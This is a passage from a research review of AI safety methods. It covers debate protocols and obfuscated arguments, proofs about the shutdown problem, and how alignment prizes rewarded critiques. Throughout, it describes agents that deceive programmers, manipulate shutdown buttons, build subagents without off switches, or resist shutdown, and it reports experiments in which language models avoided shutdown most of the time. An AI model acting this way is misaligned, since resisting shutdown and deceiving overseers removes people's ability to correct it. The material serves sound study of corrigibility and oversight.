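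The main theorem establishes completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover can guarantee itself an average reward of about *R* if it can answer every question that comes up and its arguments are stable. Soundness means that for any prover, honest or not, some estimator can hold the prover's average reward to about *R* times the share of questions it answers correctly. A prover that answers 90 per cent correctly can therefore expect at most about 0.9*R*, and does better if it stops lying. The estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's, but the amount grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so the splits have to stay small.

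The theorem guarantees only that a good estimator exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this by describing a procedure that improves the estimates until the prover can't distinguish them from the truth. Nobody can run this procedure, because each step requires the correct answers, so the theorem doesn't show whether ordinary training would find such an estimator.

### What the second repair costs

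A dishonest estimator can also exploit long arguments, which is why the honest prover needs stability. Suppose all 1,000 subclaims at the bottom of the argument are true. The estimator can say that the conclusion is false and give the same probabilities as before. It is completely wrong about the conclusion, but its estimate for each of these subclaims is off by only a thousandth, so the prover can hardly penalise it.

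An argument is stable if small errors about the subclaims can cause only a limited error about the conclusion. The 2025 theorem required the conclusion's probability to change by less than half of ε whenever the subclaims' probabilities changed by less than some small amount ε. The proofs in the paper's appendix use a looser version, in which errors may grow by up to a fixed factor from one level to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement for fuzzy questions. For instance, scientists who combine many studies often leave out each one in turn to check whether the conclusion still holds.

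But a proof in which every step must be correct isn't stable, and neither is the honest argument with 1,000 subclaims. The repair gives up such arguments, so an honest prover gets no reward for making one, but a dishonest prover can't win with one either. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and it assumes that the two AIs have similar knowledge and ability. Irving says that a prover stronger than the estimator may make arguments the estimator can't defend against.

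Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a way to make an unstable argument stable. Wherever it relies on a single human judgement, the designers gather several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. But the debate can't check whether the evidence is independent. If it isn't, the stable version may reach a different answer from the original, which puts safety at risk as well as usefulness.

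*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum note from 2026, calculates how much correlated errors could matter. Suppose each of 101 pieces of evidence has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the majority is practically never wrong. If all 101 pieces rely on the same faulty source, they are all wrong together 1 per cent of the time, and gathering more evidence from that source doesn't help. Checking the pieces one by one reveals nothing unusual. The note's author says that no specialist had checked it and that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already pointed out the gap.

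This part of the argument is sound, but the note is wrong to present a failure shared by all 101 pieces as the worst case. A fault that misleads only 51 of them, a different 51 each time, could occur almost 2 per cent of the time without raising any piece's error rate, and would make the majority wrong nearly twice as often. Neither kind of failure refutes the theorem, which assumes independence, but both show that a developer can't make up for doubtful independence by collecting more evidence.

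### Barnes's reply

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the new protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the Alignment Forum, and Barnes replied in the comments. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should be "a substantial update about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem" for recursive methods. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading.

Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving on debate, asked why. He suggested that Barnes might already have known that obfuscation need only threaten completeness, though the result should then still be significant news to most people who had worried about obfuscation. Or she might have thought the theorem's estimator was too inefficient to matter in practice. Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem. She said the 2020 post was about how to tell a certain class of honest arguments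 from obfuscated ones, and that anyone can be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She said the new protocol didn't solve the examples in that post.

Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment, and the announcement had left open whether most questions have stable arguments. He added that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Both wanted more studies with human participants. Barnes also wanted well-trained judges and a test of whether debate gets the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. The UK's Alignment Project has since listed obfuscated arguments among the problems it would fund.

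Barnes is right about the question she was answering. An honest AI with a sound argument of 1,000 necessary steps had trouble winning in 2020 and still does. But the old rules let a dishonest AI win by obfuscating, while the new ones may leave an honest AI unable to win, which is a problem a developer would much rather have. How much that problem matters depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured.

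Barnes sees two kinds of hope. One is that obfuscation seldom matters in practice, perhaps because AIs can usually find a compact, stable argument for what they know. She thinks counterexamples are easy to think of, such as an AI that has learned to translate a language without paired texts, but they may be rare. She also concedes that her honest debaters might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. The other hope is a protocol that can tell whether the debaters *would* find a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians' failure to find a mistake in a proof is informative because they can often see quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, whereas their failure to factor a huge number gives a judge very little information.

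### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested whether ordinary training of small language models would produce the honest prover and well-calibrated estimator that the theorem describes. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. The prover had to defend a proposed answer by splitting it into subclaims, and the estimator gave probabilities. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge, with a majority vote over several checks.

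Both AIs started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every training round to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts, and updated the prover every fifth round to increase its reward. This schedule follows the theory, in which the estimator responds to a prover whose strategy is already fixed. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates for each claim.

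Neither AI learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover also barely changed from the model it started from. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the larger took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50 per cent, although it had access to the passage.

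Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way language models learn, and say the failure isn't just a matter of scale. Their results don't establish that. The prover barely changed during training, so the experiment didn't test whether the incentives lead to honesty. Guan and Hou also didn't measure obfuscation. They list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely causes of the failure. They describe an ordinary two-sided debate as a baseline but report no results for it, so it's unclear whether prover-estimator debate is especially hard to train or any method would have failed in this set-up.

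Guan and Hou also say, rightly, that the results don't refute the framework. But the study identifies practical obstacles that the theorem leaves out, above all that the prover must first be able to split a claim sensibly. They recommend fixing the judge's verdicts, the subclaims and the estimator's calibration separately before training the two AIs together again. Much stronger models than theirs were available when they published in June 2026, so the experiment is worth repeating.

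### A simpler protocol and a limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed several weaknesses of the 2025 protocol. Brown-Cohen is a co-author, and a Coefficient Giving grant supported another co-author. In their version, the prover splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. The opponent can then either pick a subclaim for the next round or show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case the prover loses at once.

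For example, a prover claims that most of the 99 published papers on a question support a statistical assumption, and says that 66 do. If this conclusion is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of the 66 claims must be false. An opponent who checks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of picking a false one. If the prover had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single error would overturn the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50. The rules let the opponent reject that argument as too sensitive.

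The general method gives each subclaim a weight. The weights must be large enough that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The argument's sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest possible sum of all the weights that meets this condition. With 66 supporting papers, each needs a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. When all 1,000 subclaims must be true, a single error would overturn the conclusion, so each needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 1,000.

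The opponent then picks subclaims with probabilities proportional to their weights. If the conclusion is false, the false subclaims have a total weight of at least 1 out of ρ, so the opponent picks one with a probability of at least 1/ρ. After *d* levels, the chance of catching the lie is at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, that is one in 64. About 190 repetitions of the debate would then catch the lie with 95 per cent probability. If each claim were split into 99 subclaims, the full argument would have nearly a million subclaims at the bottom level.

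The opponent needs to know only how much the conclusion depends on each subclaim, not which subclaims are true. Its strategy is therefore an explicit calculation, whereas the 2025 theorem showed only that a suitable estimator exists. The guarantee covers every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. However, Li and colleagues still handle the same class of stable problems, and they assume that everyone has agreed beforehand how the subclaims settle the claim. If all 99 papers used the same faulty data, a debate that follows the majority could still endorse the wrong conclusion.

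They then prove that no protocol can do much better under the same conditions. Suppose the only way to learn what the judge thinks of a subclaim is to ask, and every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Then any checker that asks *m* questions will accept some false argument almost as often as the true one. The two acceptance rates differ by at most *m*/ρ*ᵈ*. For the argument with 1,000 necessary subclaims in a single split, the rates differ by at most 10 percentage points after 100 questions. This limit explains why better rules alone haven't solved the problem for long chains of reasoning.

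A builder could still look at cases outside the proof's condition. The proof treats the opponent and the judge as a single checker that learns about the subclaims only by asking, so it doesn't cover an opponent that can tell in some other way where a flaw would be, as a mathematician can with a doubtful lemma. Barnes's second hope depends on such an opponent. Li and colleagues mention that a protocol could use the opponent's own problem-solving ability, but nobody has yet turned this idea into a protocol with a proof.

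### What each step added

The 2018 proposal included a proof that held only for debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano showed that ordinary debaters could exploit that assumption, and gave a method for doing so. Doubly-efficient debate supplied a proof for debaters with limited computing power, but required them to write out their arguments in full. Prover-estimator debate removed that requirement, provided that honest arguments were stable. Li and colleagues extended the guarantee to individual questions and proved a limit on what this approach can achieve. Guan and Hou compiled a first list of what goes wrong in training, but no training run has yet shown the protocol making an AI more honest.

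The people who developed debate were often the same people who found problems with it. Christiano helped propose debate and then helped find the flaw in it, Irving helped propose it and worked on the first two repairs, and Brown-Cohen worked on all three repairs and helped prove the limit on them. A funder who tried to pay for finding flaws and developing proposals separately would have had trouble deciding which grant should cover each person.

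## Impossibility results on the shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is to design an AI agent that shuts down when its operators press a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button being pressed, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. It is easier to formalise than debate, which depends on what human judges believe. Those beliefs are hard to express in mathematics, so debate's critics spent years on physics puzzles and ambiguous sentences before anyone proved a limit. A critic can test a shutdown design by working out which actions the agent would prefer, and four invented actions can be enough to rule out a whole class of designs.

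Any two of the three requirements are easy to meet. An agent that never does anything won't interfere with its button. An agent that has no connection to the button can work competently and has no reason to touch it. An ordinary agent with a goal can work competently and shut down whenever somebody presses the button, but it has a reason to stop people from pressing it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so once it has been switched off.

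### Making the agent indifferent

In *Utility indifference* (2010), Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it had turned against humanity. The AI could still misbehave if it first took control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong wanted an AI that didn't care whether the explosion happened, so that it would have no reason to interfere with either.

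He then helped find what was wrong with the idea by co-writing *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which puts it into a small model. In the model, an agent takes an action, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent takes a final action. The agent receives a normal score for its work if nobody presses the button, and a separate score for shutting down if somebody does.

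Suppose an agent scores 10 for normal work and 4 for shutting down, and there is an even chance that somebody will press its shutdown button. Its expected score is 7. If deceiving the programmers lowers its score by 1 but ensures that nobody presses the button, it gets 9, so it deceives them. If shutting down scores 20 instead, the agent expects 15 when it leaves the button alone and 20 when it makes sure that somebody presses it. It might then do something harmful to alarm its programmers into pressing it. Setting the shutdown score to 10 removes both incentives, but only until circumstances change, for example if the agent wins the lottery and has more to lose by shutting down.

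Utility indifference keeps the two scores level by adding a correction to the shutdown score. For each first action *a*, the correction is

*f*(*a*) = E[normal score | no press, *a*] − E[shutdown score | press, *a*],

where E means the average the agent expects. With this correction, the agent expects the same total whether or not somebody presses the button, so it won't pay anything to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down when somebody does press the button, because the correction depends only on its first action, which it can no longer change. Soares and colleagues proved both points. They also proved that the agent chooses its first action exactly as an ordinary agent would if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

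That certainty causes two failures. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machinery stop safely when somebody presses the button, but it won't if doing so would hinder its normal work even slightly, no matter how dangerous the runaway machinery would be. The design also fails to meet Soares and colleagues' requirement that an agent build other agents only if they too obey shutdown commands.

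For the other failure, suppose the agent's normal score is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button is then pressed only after tails, so the normal score without a press is always 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit to doing damage after every bad outcome so that its operators would press the button.

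Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the mechanical arm problem. The agent's neglect of the machinery looked harder to fix, because it results directly from the compensation that makes the agent indifferent. Armstrong's version avoided that failure, but an agent built that way would still act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open.

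### Uncertainty as a reason to obey

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues tried to give an agent a positive reason to allow shutdown. Their robot's goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but it is uncertain what those are. It can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

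For example, the robot might think that its plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human can tell which case is real and stops the plan only when it would do harm, waiting is worth 8 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that the plan could turn out either good or bad.

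The result weakens when humans make mistakes. If the human in this example chooses wrongly with probability *q*, waiting is worth 8 − 12*q*, and the robot does better by ignoring the human once *q* is more than a third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. A robot that is certain what the human wants has no reason to defer to anyone who might be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the human is fallible, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

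An AI's uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will defer to a human if the two know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that giving either of them more information can make the AI defer more often or less often.

### A robot with a sign error

The theorem about waiting assumes that the robot is uncertain about the right things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed what can happen if a programmer has made a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns what a human wants from what the human does.)

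In Carey's example, a safe action is always worth 1 to the human. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on preferences that only the human knows. The robot knows these odds and treats the human's orders as evidence about the preferences. But in 10 per cent of cases its formula has a plus sign where there should be a minus sign, so it calculates the risky action's value as 54 instead of −50.

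The human can order this faulty robot to take the safe action, but the order makes no difference because the risky action scores at least 2 under the robot's formula, whatever the robot concludes about the human's preferences. The faulty formula and the dangerous preferences coincide 5 per cent of the time, which loses the human 2.5 on average. The other 95 per cent of cases can add at most 1.9, so the human would be better off without the robot.

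Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Carey then supposed that the programmers had hard-coded the robot to shut down on command. The human can now order the safe action, and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. This is worth 0.9 on average, because a working robot earns 1 and a faulty one does no harm. But if a faulty robot can find a route around the place where the button works, it will take that route and cause the loss again.

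Carey tried two patches. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when its formula is correct, so it never does anything useful. A simple form of utility indifference works if avoiding the button leaves the robot worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit, which the robot might gain just by reusing the button's parts.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which holds only if the robot has correct beliefs about what the human might want. But people install an off switch for when everything else has gone wrong, and that may well include the robot's description of human preferences. Carey notes that a wrong prior, the odds the robot assigns before seeing any evidence, causes the same problem.

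Testing the robot's model may not reveal a mistake in it. Other researchers had suggested that a robot should obey every order for a trial period, then act on its own judgement only if its model had predicted the orders well. Carey describes a robot that can't tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one when it acts for itself. It predicts the orders perfectly because the human seems to it to choose the same action every time. If the better action is shutting down, the robot passes the test and then ignores every command to stop.

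Carey's proposed fix was a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that would override the rest of the system. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the same framework. Designers would then need to get one module right rather than every assumption about human values. But they would also have to ensure that the robot had no incentive to remove the module, which is a large part of the original problem.

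### Two reasonable conditions that conflict

Carey's examples and those of Soares and colleagues show that particular designs fail. Maximilian Snyder's *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* (2023) proves that no agent can always satisfy two conditions that many designs seem to need. The paper won Snyder $11,000 in a prize contest. In what follows, *S* stands for shutdown and *U* for the utility function that describes the agent's normal goals.

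- **Sane pure bets:** if P(*S* | *X*) = P(*S* | *Y*) and E(*U* | *X*) > E(*U* | *Y*), the agent prefers action *X* to action *Y*.
- **Weak indifference:** if E(*U* | *X*, *S*) > E(*U* | *Y*, *S*) and E(*U* | *X*, not *S*) > E(*U* | *Y*, not *S*), the agent prefers action *X* to action *Y*.

Sane pure bets means that when two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent chooses the one that serves its goals better. Weak indifference means that if one action is better whether or not shutdown happens, the agent chooses it, even if another action would make a favourable outcome more likely. An agent that broke this condition would give up utility to change its chance of shutdown.

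The following numbers illustrate the conflict. They are not Snyder's own.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility with shutdown | Utility without shutdown | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | −1 | 9 | 8 |
| D | 0.1 | 11 | 1 | 2 |

A and B carry the same chance of shutdown, so sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer A, which has the higher expected utility, and for the same reason to prefer C to D. B is better than C with shutdown (0 against −1) and without it (10 against 9), and D is better than A with shutdown (11 against 10) and without it (1 against 0). Weak indifference therefore requires the agent to prefer B to C and D to A. Together, the two conditions require the agent to prefer A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A, which is a cycle.

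Snyder's example is a war between Northland and Southland. The agent isn't supposed to care who wins, so a Southland victory stands in for shutdown. The agent sends a courier to one of the countries with a bet on which side will win. The courier is a pacifist, and he is so persuasive that the country he visits loses nine times in ten. A winning bet pays 1, and the courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting.

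Divided by ten, the table's figures for B and C match Snyder's for betting on Northland, with the courier going to Northland and Southland respectively. A and D correspond to his bets on Southland, but each of their payoffs is 0.1 higher. His version is more symmetrical, with two sensible bets worth 0.8 each and two foolish ones worth 0.1 each. One commenter suggested that the agent could avoid favouring either side by tossing a coin between the two sensible bets. In the table, the sensible bets aren't tied, since A is worth 9 and C is worth 8. In both versions, the conditions rank the four actions in a circle, whether or not the agent can toss a coin.

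Snyder also showed how to build a similar situation for any utility function that gives different values to at least two outcomes, so a designer can't avoid the problem by choosing better goals. The proof gives a quick test of any new proposal, because the proposal must break one of the conditions. An ordinary utility maximiser chooses A and breaks weak indifference. An agent with utility indifference considers only what happens without shutdown, so it chooses B, which is worth 1, over A, which is worth 9. Snyder points out that such an agent would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even when a press is very likely.

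Several commenters disputed whether a safe agent should satisfy these conditions at all. One imagined an AI that could raise human intelligence either through careful studies or with a virus that also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. If both plans carry almost no chance of shutdown and the virus works sooner, sane pure bets favours the virus. The example is a good objection to the condition as a definition of safe behaviour, but it doesn't affect the proof. Snyder agreed that the two conditions didn't cover everything and recommended looking for agents that break one of them in clear, limited ways.

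Another approach is to give the agent separate rewards instead of combining everything in a single score. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment where the agent can switch itself off without penalty or tamper with its own reward for a large gain. The paper proposes a strict ranking of rewards, in which the agent considers its task only after it has satisfied the safety rewards. Soares and colleagues had already noted that if preserving the ability to shut down takes absolute priority, an agent may spend its resources repeatedly checking that ability.

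### A list of conditions to break

Soares and colleagues studied agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, later proved three theorems from weaker conditions, most of which look harmless. Anybody who wants to be sure that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone must make it violate at least one of these conditions.

The First Theorem covers situations in which the agent can change only the chance that somebody presses the button. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens when nobody presses the button, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers what happens when somebody does. It leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two outcomes.

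The Second Theorem shows that this lack of preference is rare. An agent that discovers facts might find between 0 and 5 of them in either a short run or a long one. Between runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and Thornley proves that the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. For instance, if it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 3 facts in a long run to 3 in a short one.

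The Third Theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to prevent shutdown. A useful agent should be patient enough to prefer finding 101 facts at the next step to finding 50 now. Such an agent will also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. More patient agents will give up even more.

For each condition, Thornley asked whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether violating it would keep the agent safe to shut down.

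| Condition | What it means | What happens if the agent breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Other available options don't affect its preference between two options | Utility indifference does this, with the failures described above |
| Backward Induction | It predicts its next choice and plans accordingly | It can't think even one step ahead |
| Better Chances | It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers | It can't act sensibly under uncertainty |
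| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z | Hard to see how this would help |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to it | Hard to see how this would help |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't mind tampering with the button as such | Its aversion to tampering may be too narrow or too weak |
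| Patience | It will give up something now for more later | It becomes less useful |
| Completeness | It can rank any two options or is exactly indifferent between them | The option Thornley went on to develop |

Thornley doubts that developers could be confident in the natural approach of training the agent to dislike tampering with its button. An agent punished for blocking the button may learn to avoid only the methods developers tested, and still mislead people, build a decoy button or copy itself elsewhere. Its aversion might also be too weak when it finds an unusually good opportunity. Soares and colleagues had similarly objected that a penalty for deception gives an agent a motive to find methods that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

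In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this condition is easier to violate than Thornley suggests. Thornley's theorem doesn't include a human asking the agent to stop. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, so an agent with some concern for human wishes should usually comply, even if it would otherwise prefer to keep running. Thorstad accepts that an agent might not always do what people want, but he thinks it is a much stronger claim that it would ignore an emphatic warning and cause a catastrophe.

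This is essentially the off-switch argument, and Carey's robot is a counterexample to it, because the robot treats the human's orders as evidence and still does the worst thing available. Thorstad argues that someone has to show such agents are likely, which neither Carey's example nor Thornley's theorems do. Thorstad examines experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models maths problems and told them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. When the instructions told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Newer models have replaced all three, and nothing serious was at stake in the task. The results show that clear requests often work but sometimes don't, which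 isn't enough to settle the dispute.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's cursory review found no condition for which both answers were a clear yes, but he thought Completeness deserved more work. An agent violates Completeness if it has a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that small improvements don't remove. For example, someone may have no preference between careers in law and music, and still have none if the law firm offers another £100 a year. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra money would have made them prefer law.

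*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have such a gap between any two courses of events of different lengths. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. The fact-finding agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 between runs of the same length, but it would have no preference between any short run and any long one. It could therefore lack a preference in all 36 pairs. Thornley proves that under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It would work hard whatever the length of its run, and wouldn't give anything up to change that length.

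Snyder proves that this agent must sometimes bet badly. If it ignores the chance of an early shutdown, it will rank A and B the same way whether that chance is 90 per cent or 10 per cent. At 90 per cent, A is worth 9 and B is worth 1, and at 10 per cent the values are reversed, so the agent violates the sane pure bets condition at least once. Thornley's proposal allows this kind of mistake in order to produce an agent that has no stake in its own survival.

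Economists and philosophers have a standard objection that others can exploit an agent with incomplete preferences. The fact-finding agent has no preference between a long run with 5 facts and a short run with 3, so it might swap the first for the second. It might then swap the short run for a long run with 4 facts, which it likes less than the run it started with. Thornley's answer is resolute choice, in which the agent settles on a plan and keeps to it, so it never accepts the second swap after making the first.

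Thorstad's stronger objection concerns the value that the agent gives up. Thornley and several colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid, where an agent can make its run longer by moving onto a certain square. Thorstad imagines a grid with two coins, where a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent extends it. An ordinary agent would often learn to extend the run and collect both coins. An agent trained by the researchers' method would choose between the two lengths at random, then collect as many coins as it could in that time. The researchers would rate this agent almost perfectly useful, because their measure compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length. Thorstad points out that the agent would still choose the short run about half the time even if the long one offered a thousand coins. He calls this loss of performance in exchange for safety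 a high safety tax.

The researchers conceded that their measure differs from everyday usefulness, and that the expected number of coins is closer to it. Thornley still maintains that agents of this kind can be useful. The loss is hard to avoid, because an agent that will give something up for a longer run also has a reason to resist shutdown. The operators could often extend the run themselves, which would keep the loss small, but it would be large when only the agent knows about the thousand coins.

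The most important objection for safety, which Soares and colleagues had raised against utility indifference, is that the agent might build other agents that don't shut down. In a forum discussion, Thornley conceded that the structure of POST "by itself doesn't give us any guarantees here". If building such agents looked worthwhile for every possible length of run, a POST agent would do it. But he argued that the easiest way for an AI to make another agent is to copy itself, and exact copies would have the same safe preferences. To make a capable agent with different preferences, it would probably have to train one, and would then face its own alignment problem. He added that a POST agent wouldn't spend resources to avoid an early shutdown, so it wouldn't spend them to hide what it was building, and people would probably notice.

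The point about hiding is less convincing than the point about copies. People who discovered an unauthorised agent might delete it and leave its maker running. The maker would then lose something in a run of any length, so it would have a reason to hide its work unrelated to its own shutdown. The point about copies also doesn't cover the example Soares and colleagues used in 2015. Software that controls heavy machinery doesn't have to be a copy of the agent or the product of a training run, and the agent could write it without an off switch.

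## What prize judges have paid breakers for

In the same 2023 contest, Snyder's impossibility proof won $11,000 and an early version of Thornley's theorems won $16,000. Contests are useful evidence of how funders value breaking, because judges put a dollar value on finished work and often say what they liked about it. Three contests between 2017 and 2023 paid out a total of about $400,000. A few researchers have also offered money to anyone who could find a flaw in their work.

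To work out how much of this went to breakers, this section classifies each award as breaking, building or neither. An award counts as breaking if the winning work's main result is that a particular proposal, or a defined class of proposals, fails. It counts as building if the main result is a method, a guarantee for a method, or a repair. All other awards count as neither, including those for general lists of the ways AI systems can go wrong. If a winner entered several pieces, the class depends on the piece the judges emphasised. "Borderline" marks awards that a reader with a looser rule could reasonably call breaking.

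### The AI Alignment Prize

Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) offered a prize for "technical, philosophical and strategic ideas for AI alignment". They received more than 40 entries for the first round, in the last two months of 2017, and raised the prize money from a planned $5,000 to $15,000. Christiano funded three more rounds in 2018. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) reported 37 entries for the second round and only 12 entrants for the third in their results announcements. The last round had 10 entries. The prize's page on LessWrong, the forum where the organisers announced the results, gives the total paid as $50,000, but its figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000.

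| Round | Winner | Award | Work | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Garrabrant | $5,000 | Ways that optimising a proxy can go wrong | Neither, borderline |
| 1 | Baumann | $2,000 | Failsafes in an AI's goals, to deflect threats | Building |
| 1 | Kosoy | $2,000 | Performance guarantees for agents that learn goals from each other | Building |
| 1 | Maxwell | $2,000 | A proposal for friendly AI | Building |
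| 1 | Mennen | $2,000 | Learning the goals of simple agents | Building |
| 1 | Oesterheld | $2,000 | Which decision theories different training environments produce | Neither |
| 2 | Everitt and Hutter | $5,000 | Sources of misalignment in reinforcement learning | Neither, borderline |
| 2 | Garrabrant | $4,000 | Several short conceptual posts | Neither |
| 2 | Armstrong | $3,000 | Gaps in the definition of human values, with workarounds | Building |
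| 2 | Kosoy | $2,000 | A way to limit extreme optimisation | Building |
| 2 | Zhu | $1,000 | Ways of framing alignment problems | Neither |
| 3 | Kosoy | $7,500 | A research agenda based on learning theory | Building |
| 3 | Turner | $2,500 | A method for limiting side effects, with a repair | Building |
| 4 | Turner | $7,500 | A penalty for having a large impact | Building |
| 4 | Demski and Garrabrant | $7,500 | Theory of agents that are part of the world they act in | Neither |
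| 4 | Carey | $2,500 | Answers to three problems with a shutdown design | Building, borderline |
| 4 | Dai | $2,500 | Neglected problems in human-AI safety | Neither, borderline |

The judges awarded $33,000 for building and nothing for breaking. The four borderline awards total $15,000, a quarter of the money. Garrabrant's first prize was for a new way of dividing up Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking a goal once people optimise for the measure. The faked video in the diamond vault is an example. The judges considered the law widely known but the division very valuable. They praised Everitt and Hutter for a detailed and rigorous account that tied together earlier work. A breaker could use either work to attack many proposals, but neither is itself a refutation.

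The second round attracted at least one impossibility result. Armstrong entered a theorem about inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. The theorem shows that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how well they pursue it, and that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help. The organisers accepted the entry, but when they gave Armstrong third prize, they cited his posts on resolving under-defined human values and praised him for suggesting workarounds. They may have liked those posts more than the theorem.

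In the third round, a builder won money for repairing a flaw that a critic had stressed. Alexander Turner had proposed whitelisting, in which an AI may cause only the kinds of change on an approved list. Abram Demski commented that its most damning failure seemed to be "clinginess", meaning that the AI would also try to stop other people from causing changes that weren't on the list. Turner found a solution after about five hours on a flight and spent another eight hours writing it up. He received $2,500 for the original idea and the repair together. Demski's comment wasn't an entry and earned nothing, though he shared a first prize for other work in the next round.

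The organisers stopped after the fourth round because participation kept falling and they didn't think the prize was worth continuing in that form. One of them later said that it offered too little money and prestige, that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and that it wasn't fun to run a project that didn't grow. The prize did carry some prestige. CHAI (2019), the Berkeley research centre where Turner had been an intern, announced his fourth-round win on its website. Some potential entrants thought the money would go to established researchers for work those researchers would have done anyway.

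Christiano had already answered a similar complaint about Everitt and Hutter's 67-page paper. He wanted people who do good alignment work to have plenty of money, and he thought that excluding work already under way would push winners to exaggerate how much the prize had influenced them. The prize did influence some winners. Garrabrant's piece on Goodhart's law had sat in a drafts folder for months, about a fifth written, and he said he probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize.

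The organisers chose not to publish the losing entries, because they thought much of the prize's value came from drawing attention only to the winners. As a result, outsiders cannot tell how many refutations lost.

### ARC's novelty bar

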